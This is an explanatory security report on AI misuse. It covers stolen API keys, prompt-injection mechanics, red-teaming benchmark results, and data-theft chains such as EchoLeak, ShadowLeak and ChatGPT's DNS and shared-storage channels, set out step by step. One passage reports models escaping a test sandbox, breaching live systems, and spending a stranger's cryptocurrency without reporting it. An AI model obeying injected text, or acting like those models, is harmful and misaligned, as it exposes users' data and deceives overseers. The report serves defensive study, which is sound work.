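Attackers need an account as well as a jailbreak, and providers can ban accounts. Stolen access gets attackers around this problem. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing its requests with those of the keys' owners. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

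Developers carelessly leave many of these keys in public code, phone apps and websites, where thieves use automated tools to search for them. In the cases Anthropic describes, the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

Stolen keys also supply unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to leading models. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

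Another Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously robbed hotel-booking companies, then targeted the AI industry. The criminal used prompt injection, planting instructions where one vendor's automated test system would read them, and obtained that vendor's keys for several AI providers. In a follow-up campaign, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated aim was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

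In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of one group in this trade, a network it calls Storm-2139, in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft alleged that they had used customers' exposed credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, altered what the service would do, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The alleged customers wanted images rather than help with hacking, but the business worked in much the same way, selling stolen access together with a way around the safeguards.

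This market weakens account bans as a defense. An attacker who loses a $4 key can buy another and keep retrying a jailbreak. Suspending a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it.

### How much the models add

The case for a large effect rests mainly on speed and scale. Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the Mexican campaign, one operator worked across nine organizations. Dragos found that the attacker's software for controlling hacked machines went from basic to professional in two days, and judged that tool development that normally takes days or weeks had taken hours.

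These comparisons depend on expert judgment about how long the work usually takes. None of the reports measures how the same attackers would have performed without a model. The evidence is more persuasive where an attacker clearly lacked knowledge that the model supplied. The Monterrey attacker showed no real understanding of industrial systems and, according to SOCRadar, asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems during the campaign.

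OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. By then, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) still found attackers combining AI with older tools, and sometimes using several models for different parts of an operation.

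Attackers in a broader sample from Anthropic also used its chatbot mostly for ordinary help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used Claude to write or improve malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, as the attackers did in the best-known campaigns.

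But the share of accounts in the sample that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. More users were asking for help that implied they were already inside a network. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyze. Their score also counts potential harm, so a user who makes a working malicious program can score highly without attacking anyone. The rise is therefore better evidence of what people asked Claude to do than of how much damage they caused.

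Old methods still account for most of the damage. In the Mexican breach, the attacker's 20 custom exploits all targeted flaws that were already public. Anthropic writes that the operations in its 2026 report used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. Yet the Changsha group and the French-speaking activist both found flaws that nobody had documented. Those flaws may have been of familiar types, but finding them used to require scarce skills. OpenAI's 2025 conclusion therefore probably understates what attackers could do with the models of 2026.

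Some striking recent intrusions involved no malicious user, so they are little help in understanding criminals. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the models broke in because they were trying to solve the test. It had switched off certain safeguards for the test, and an unreleased research model carried out much of the intrusion. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that OpenAI models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took records that were not public. Another model, left without funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and did not mention it in its report.

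These incidents show that recent models can carry out intrusions without a hacker's guidance. Nobody had to jailbreak the models, and the incidents are not evidence of what a criminal can get from a public chatbot whose safeguards are on. Counting them as jailbreak attacks would exaggerate the threat from jailbreakers and obscure the separate risk that a model may break into a system while working on a legitimate task.

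Outsiders have reason to read the providers' reports with some caution. Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage campaign names no victims and lists none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. The company suggested that the case probably reflected how attackers use all leading models, but acknowledged that it could see only how they used Claude. Its 2026 report includes technical traces for several campaigns, which makes those accounts easier to check.

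Dragos also objects to some of the public discussion of AI attacks. In its investigations, it has not seen AI systems compromise and disrupt infrastructure on their own, and it found that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial equipment. But it warns that models make such equipment easier to notice for intruders who are already inside an office network.

Anthropic concedes part of this argument, writing that greater autonomy makes an attack faster and cheaper but not necessarily more harmful, and that people still choose the targets and decide how to profit. A human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 report.

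## How prompt injection turns text into commands

The attackers in those campaigns typed their requests to the model themselves, from accounts that a provider could ban. An outsider who plants instructions in an email or web page doesn't need an account. A language model can treat the planted text as a command because of how it processes input.

### From an email to an action

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One of the new messages is a marketing email from an attacker. It contains a passage that tells the assistant to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, it goes roughly like this:

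1. The mail tool returns the messages as text. The assistant's software copies them into the context window between markers that label them as tool output.
2. The software splits the context window into tokens and turns each one into numbers. The markers become tokens too, in the same sequence as the emails and the user's question.
3. The model computes its next token from the whole sequence. How much each passage affects the result depends on patterns the model learned in training.
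4. The planted passage has enough influence that the likeliest continuation is a tool call marking the deadline email as read.
5. The software receives a properly formed call from a model that has permission to manage the mailbox, and executes it.

Nothing in the tool call records which passage led to it. The call would look the same if the user had asked for it.

Training a model to give tool output little authority makes the fourth step less likely, but an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works. Software can remove exact copies of the real markers from outside text, so an email cannot end its own section and open a new one. The attacker can still write something that looks like a marker or a new message from the user, and the model may treat it as real.

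Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, argue that attackers can exploit every proposed fix of this sort. Attackers can add their own delimiters when developers use them to mark off untrusted text, and can claim a high rank when developers rank instructions by authority. This is a good argument against relying completely on such measures, but a measure that attackers can imitate may still stop most attacks.

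Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction in outside text, because people ask assistants to follow a setup guide, act on a colleague's email or fix the problems listed in a code review. All of these tasks involve instructions somebody else wrote, and the model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to carry out. In the deadline example, marking an email as read is a routine task for a mail assistant.

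### Why the database fix has no equivalent

SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, has a reliable fix. An online shop that looks up orders by surname can first send the database the command with a gap where the surname belongs. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the surname, then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value to look up, so the input can't change that structure.

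Computer processors have a comparable protection. They can mark an area of memory as data and block anything stored there from running as a program.

Both protections work because the machine can handle commands and data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model has no such separation. The model only predicts the next token from the earlier ones, whatever their source. The NCSC worries that developers who think of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection will wait for a complete fix that may never come. It compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an unauthorized person can trick into using its authority.

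In 2023, when few chatbots could take actions, Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers could control applications remotely by planting text where the applications would retrieve it. They warned that retrieved text could act like program code. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

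The NCSC argues that a model has no guaranteed boundary between instructions and data. Such a model may still resist nearly every attack, and software outside it can still block a tool call. Only testing can show how often attacks succeed.

### How a fixed test can mislead

An early CAISI experiment, published in January 2025, is a warning about how to do that testing. It used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich researchers that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

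CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then had a team write new attacks for this model. The team developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on others it had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both measurements, so the earlier 11% success rate mainly reflected the age of the attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know the details of a victim's setup.

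CAISI also tested more dangerous attacks, planting instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and send personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with each type of instruction. Among the five tasks behind CAISI's 57% average, running a malicious script had a high success rate, while stealing files and demanding a ransom had a low one. Even a low rate matters for a task like that, because one success could cause serious harm.

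Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and its rates are weak evidence about current products. The problem with fixed tests remains. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models pass nearly every case in them, and it now relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training.

### The Gray Swan competition

Competitions are another way to collect new attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran one over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool, and Dziemian and colleagues analyzed the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts. The UK institute and several AI companies helped design the 41 scenarios. Staff from CAISI and from companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, co-wrote the paper. To reduce bias,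 Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants.

In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare or home automation. In 15 it worked on code, and in the other eight it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Participants could write only in one fixed place, such as the body of an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

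Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Opus in 13 of them. Successes continued at a fairly steady pace as attempts accumulated, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones resisted better, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet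 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. A company's training methods seem to affect resistance to attacks more than a model's capability does.

**Concealment.** Users normally read an agent's final reply, not the long record of its tool calls. So in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Some scenarios required more, such as a reply that misled the user about what the agent had done.

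This rule makes the headline rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and in about 53% of those cases its reply also passed the check. The most robust models took the action 1% to 3% of the time. When Opus 4.5 took it, its reply passed in about 24% of cases. A reply that reveals the attack is useful to the user, but it may come after the agent has sent the money or the file.

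After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 successful ones against all 13 competition models and two others. They left out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. They worked 16% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

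Attacks carried over from strong models to weak ones but hardly ever in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to beat a well-trained one, and that other models share this weakness. If so, an attacker who does not know which model a victim uses would do best to practice on the most robust one available.

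A few attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts saying that the model was inside a simulation with its own control panel. Versions of this text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The most successful general technique was imitating the model's private reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the winning attacks on other models, imitations of delimiters and of messages from the user or the assistant were among the techniques that carried over best, working about 30% of the time. These results fit the argument that the model has learned to treat text as authoritative when it resembles text from an authoritative source.

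CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that comparing models in this way can help users decide which one to trust with an agent's work. CAISI notes that its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek also found them easier to hijack than leading U.S. models. Attackers more often got the DeepSeek models to send phishing emails, run malicious programs and give away login credentials.

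Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the names of the agent's tools. Participants did have that advantage, but their mixed skill lowered the rates. Anyone could enter, a small number of people produced a large share of the successes, and the average includes every failed attempt by a beginner. An expert with the same information would probably do better than the average.

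The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 depended heavily on who wrote them. It was 0.5% across all attempts in the competition and 2.5% for the collection of attacks that had already beaten some model. On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

### What repeated attempts add

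The benchmark with the 4.7% result also measured repeated attempts by the attacker. If *k* attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, this formula gives a far higher success rate for large *k* than The Decoder reports.

| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
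| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The most likely reason, as with CAISI's 25 attempts, is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks worked 47% of the time in ten out of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90, the average success rate for a single attempt would still be 4.7%. After ten attempts, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in the ten weak scenarios, so the rate would be about 10%, and more attempts would not raise it. The measured rates lie between this extreme and the formula's prediction. Attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios, only after many attempts in others, and not even after 100 attempts in a good number of them.

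The average matters less to someone deploying an agent than whether their own use resembles one of the weak scenarios. A company whose agent does a single job all day may face a risk much higher or lower than the average.

The same reasoning gives a minimum success rate for single attempts when a company publishes only the result for many. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts cannot be more than 15 times the average chance per attempt. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI reports a rate of 27.0% in 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the average rate per attempt was at least 1.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate in 15 attempts was 8.5%, or at least 0.57% per attempt. This is not comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition, which was the rate for single attempts.

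Attackers can spread their attempts across many victims by sending the same planted text to thousands of mailboxes or putting it on a web page that many agents visit. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and reaches 1,000 agents, it will hijack five of them on average, even if each agent encounters it only once. Real attacks would usually succeed less often because the text could not be tailored to each user's conversation, but sending more email costs almost nothing.

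### The newest models and the settings they work in

Recent models resist prompt injection much better than those in the competition. Most of the comparable figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks, which reuses attacks that succeeded in its competitions. OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks from two rounds in early 2026. The Decoder reports Anthropic's published results.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Source |
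|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Within each company, the improvement is clear. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The share that succeeded therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

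After Opus 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and described it as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for injection. Later that month, the company reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it published. However, a model can become more resistant to injection without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its own user. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of agents without the finished product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared.

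Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5's 2.8% is not a reliable estimate for the new model, because resistance to attack does not improve with every release.

A single rate for each model also leaves out large differences between the settings in which agents work. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. The order varied by model. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both most vulnerable when operating a computer, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro in that setting succeeded 16.2% of the time.

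The contrast was even sharper for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. One possible reason is that a screenshot combines the attacker's text and the legitimate parts of a page in one image, so the model has fewer clues about who wrote what.

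Anthropic's later models have narrowed this gap. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. No attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That is an impressive result, but a test of this size cannot show that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, the test would have a one in 20 chance of finding no vulnerable situations if about 2.3% of them were vulnerable. Attackers also don't choose their targets at random, so they may succeed more often than that percentage suggests.

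Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's coding tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Of the attacks tested on the older Opus 4.6, none had succeeded. Either Opus 4.8 was worse at resisting attacks on coding agents or the attacks had become stronger, and it is impossible to tell which from the two Opus rates alone.

An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. Astra shows a smaller gap in the same direction, resisting 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79% of indirect attacks.

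Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between one company's models. The table's figures come from two companies, each of which tested its own models and decided what to publish. Gray Swan updates its set of attacks, so results published months apart may not come from the same test. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, and the results for Opus 4.6 show that safeguards alone can change a rate by more than 20 percentage points. Reasoning can also affect the rate. In the transfer tests, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Most models in the competition itself ran with reasoning off.

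The benchmark may also favor companies that have seen more of its attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating company the successful attacks on its own models and on open models, to help it improve its defenses. This is sensible for security, but a model trained on those attacks, or on similar ones, may do better on the benchmark than against new kinds of attack.

Outside tests can partly correct for this, although outside testers, like developers, may have an interest in the results. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks and so benefits when models look vulnerable, built a benchmark around long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4, which the company says no other known benchmark has broken. Despite PromptArmor's interest,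 the result is a reason not to treat a near-zero attack success rate on one benchmark as proof that a model is immune.

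## How injected commands take data out

Security researchers have repeatedly used prompt injection to take private data out of commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The researchers had to get the model to obey the injected commands and also find a route by which the data could reach them. Companies have usually responded by closing that route.

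### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things an agent must have before an attacker can steal data through it:

1. access to private data
2. exposure to content that an attacker could have written
3. a way to send information to a place the attacker can see

An attacker can use an injected command to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content where the attacker can place instructions, and can send information out. If it can't send information out, the agent may still obey the attacker and collect the data, but the attacker never receives it.

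Removing a condition protects data better than making the model harder to fool. Repeated attempts may eventually fool even a resistant model, but they cannot get data out of a system that has no way to send it. This protection covers only theft, so an assistant that cannot send anything can still obey an instruction to hide an email about a contract deadline.

The three conditions are hard to separate in a useful product. A mailbox can meet all of them, since it holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and an assistant with permission to send can forward what it finds. Willison's example is an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them. Even a chatbot with no connected accounts holds private data once its user describes a medical problem or uploads a contract.

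The ways data can leave a system are also easy to overlook. Any tool that can request a web page can send out stolen text by including it in the address it requests. The website's owner can then read the text in the server's ordinary log of visits. An image or a link in the chatbot's reply can send text out the same way.

By mid-2025, Willison could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Slack and Anthropic's iPhone app. The companies promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes help people who use a single company's product as it comes. But someone who connects tools from several makers may recreate all three conditions in a combination that none of the makers has checked. Willison advises such users to avoid any combination that meets all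 three conditions.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organization's email, files and chat messages. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security used this difference to build an attack they called EchoLeak, which has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software flaws. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' own account:

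1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its instructions seem to be meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves part of the email, which enters the context window together with internal material.
3. Following the email, Copilot picks out the most sensitive information in its context and adds it to a web address, which it includes in its reply as the location of an image.
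4. Microsoft's software normally removes links to outside sites from Copilot's replies. This address gets through because it is in a less common format that the filter does not recognize.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image without being asked. It may load images only from an approved list of sites, but the list includes a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages from other sites on request.
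6. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the stolen data in it.

The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source. An employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

The researchers reached this version in stages. The first required the employee to click a link. The next used an image, but worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The researchers removed that requirement by using Teams. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also used an email to make the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The employee had to click that link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

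Although EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack, it begins only when an employee asks Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many common workplace subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics but doesn't say how often, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attack would have been against a real company.

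Microsoft could have interrupted the attack at several points. If the Teams service had refused to fetch outside pages, the email would still have controlled Copilot's answer, but this automatic route would have failed. The attacker could then have gone back to the version with a link and hoped the user would click it, so blocking one route protects the data only if no other route is open.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft received a private report of the flaw in January 2025, made the first repairs in April and completed the fix in May. Microsoft and Aim published the details on June 11. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. Ravia adds that no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented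 the attack.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is accurate only in the sense that it worked on a commercial product, since no attacker is known to have used it. They also write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then, which undervalues the earlier demonstrations on Willison's list. EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without the user clicking anything.

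The flaw's severity is also debatable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the U.S. National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave it 7.5. Both entries describe a flaw that an outsider could exploit over a network without special access and without any action by the victim. The difference mattered little to customers because Microsoft repaired its own servers.

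An attacker using EchoLeak had to decide in advance what to ask for. A later attack on Copilot removed this limit. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) reports that researchers at the data security company Rubrik took control of a chat after its user asked about a malicious document. They could then send Copilot new prompts, read its answers and choose the next question, so they didn't have to guess which information would be valuable.

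### The ways out of ChatGPT

ChatGPT has had a series of similar flaws, each of which let data out by a different route. Security companies found all of the cases below, and none of the published accounts identifies a victim.

| Case and finder | How data got out | What the victim did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak (Radware) | The agent visited a web address | Used ChatGPT's research agent with Gmail connected | Early August 2025 |
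| DNS channel (Check Point) | ChatGPT's code environment looked up website names | Pasted in a prompt or used a malicious custom GPT | February 20, 2026 |
| Shared internal service (Check Point) | One account left data where another could read it | Opened a shared chat or custom GPT and asked a question | Before publication in September 2026 |
| Lockdown Mode bypass (Check Point) | A pop-up window opened from a page preview | Opened a crafted chat or used a malicious prompt or GPT; no click needed in the desktop app | September 18, 2026 |

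Links and images in replies are the oldest way for injected commands to take data out. The first theft from ChatGPT on Willison's list dates from April 2023. Companies can completely stop data from leaving this way by not displaying links or images, as Amazon did with links in its business assistant, Amazon Q. But users then lose links they might want, so many products try to block only the dangerous ones, as Copilot's filter did.

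ChatGPT was still vulnerable to data theft after the early routes for taking data out were closed. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, some of which could expose private information from ChatGPT's saved memories about its users.

#### The agent's own web requests

ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information over many steps and can read a connected Gmail account. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that included it. The agent read both the private data and the attacker's instructions from the mailbox, and visiting the address sent the data out. The attack did not need the victim's browser or a click from the victim.

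The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer and the employer's network monitoring might have shown no sign of it. Only OpenAI could have seen the outgoing requests, so a customer would have had to rely on it to notice them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the case is not evidence of a campaign against real victims. But the lack of known victims is less reassuring here than it would be for a theft that leaves traces on the victim's own machine.

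Radware reported the flaw in June 2025 and published it in September, after OpenAI had fixed it. That fix blocked one form of the attack but did not remove the model's tendency to follow instructions in the email. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, Radware then found a way around the fix with modest effort and named the new version ZombieAgent. Like the original, ZombieAgent sent data directly from OpenAI's servers, and it could leave instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI patched it on December 16, 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

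#### DNS lookups

ChatGPT can write and run programs, for example to analyze a spreadsheet. It runs them in a container, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container could still use DNS, the system that translates a website's name into the numerical address computers use.

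A DNS request can pass through several servers before it reaches the one responsible for the name. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and see every name that other computers look up under it. A program can therefore send the attacker a message by splitting it into pieces and looking up names that contain them. The replies can carry information back, and Check Point's researchers used them to run their own commands inside the container. Those commands did not pass through the model, so its safety training could not stop them.

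This attack required some action by the victim. In one version, the user copied a prompt advertised online as a way to get better results or unlock paid features. In the other, the user opened a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else had set up with their own instructions and files. The user was not asked to approve sending data in either version.

Check Point demonstrated the second version with a GPT that posed as a personal doctor. The test user uploaded lab results and described symptoms. ChatGPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the medical conclusions. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed the container could not send data, so it did not recognize the lookups as a transfer. Asking the chatbot therefore does not reveal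 whether data has been stolen.

The malicious GPT is hard to classify as prompt injection because the person who builds a GPT writes its standing instructions. The attacker is in effect the operator, whose instructions ChatGPT generally should follow. Training the model to distrust emails and web pages does not help much against an attacker in this position. The user depends instead on the rule that no GPT may send data to an outside service without the user's approval, which the DNS channel bypassed.

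OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

#### A shared internal service

The second method Check Point found did not need an internet connection. ChatGPT's containers sometimes install extra software, and OpenAI kept copies of it in an internal Artifactory store so that the containers would not have to download it from public sites. Containers for different accounts could not communicate with each other, but all of them could reach the store.

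Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains that the containers could also attach notes to the stored files and read notes that other accounts had left. Check Point called the result a "shared clipboard". Larger amounts of data could go through in pieces. The attacker used the notes to leave commands for the victim's ChatGPT and to collect the results.

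The attack began when the victim opened a shared conversation or custom GPT containing hidden instructions and asked an ordinary question. In Check Point's test, ChatGPT answered the question normally. In the same turn, it retrieved a command from the store, searched the test account's Gmail and left the email data for the attacker. The only visible sign was a "Talked to Gmail" label, which appeared too late for the user to prevent the access.

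The potential damage depended on which services the user had connected. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub among the other services at risk. An attacker could still have taken the contents of the chat from someone with no connected services. OpenAI shut down the store that Check Point had tested. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*, says the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report, but the published accounts do not give an exact date for the closure.

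This case extends the third condition for theft. An attacker who has an account on the same service needs the data only to reach a place that both accounts can read, which can be inside the service. A company that checks only for external connections could miss this kind of theft.

#### Page previews

The third Check Point finding was a way around Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting meant to stop data from leaving. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an option for people with higher security needs that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and outside services. Willison (2026) welcomed it because it restricts the third condition with fixed rules, which an attacker cannot persuade a model to ignore.

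Fixed rules still have to cover every way data can leave. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page whose code appears in a chat. Because that code may be malicious, the preview runs in a sandbox, a restricted part of the browser that cannot read the user's ChatGPT data and needs permission to contact other sites. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a page could get around ChatGPT's block on pop-up windows and open one without the sandbox's restrictions. That window could then carry chat messages to an attacker.

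In the desktop app, this could happen without a click. The attacker also controlled what the pop-up showed, so it could display a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the victim to install malicious software, though that version required a click. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers. Check Point published its findings in early November, almost seven weeks after the fix.

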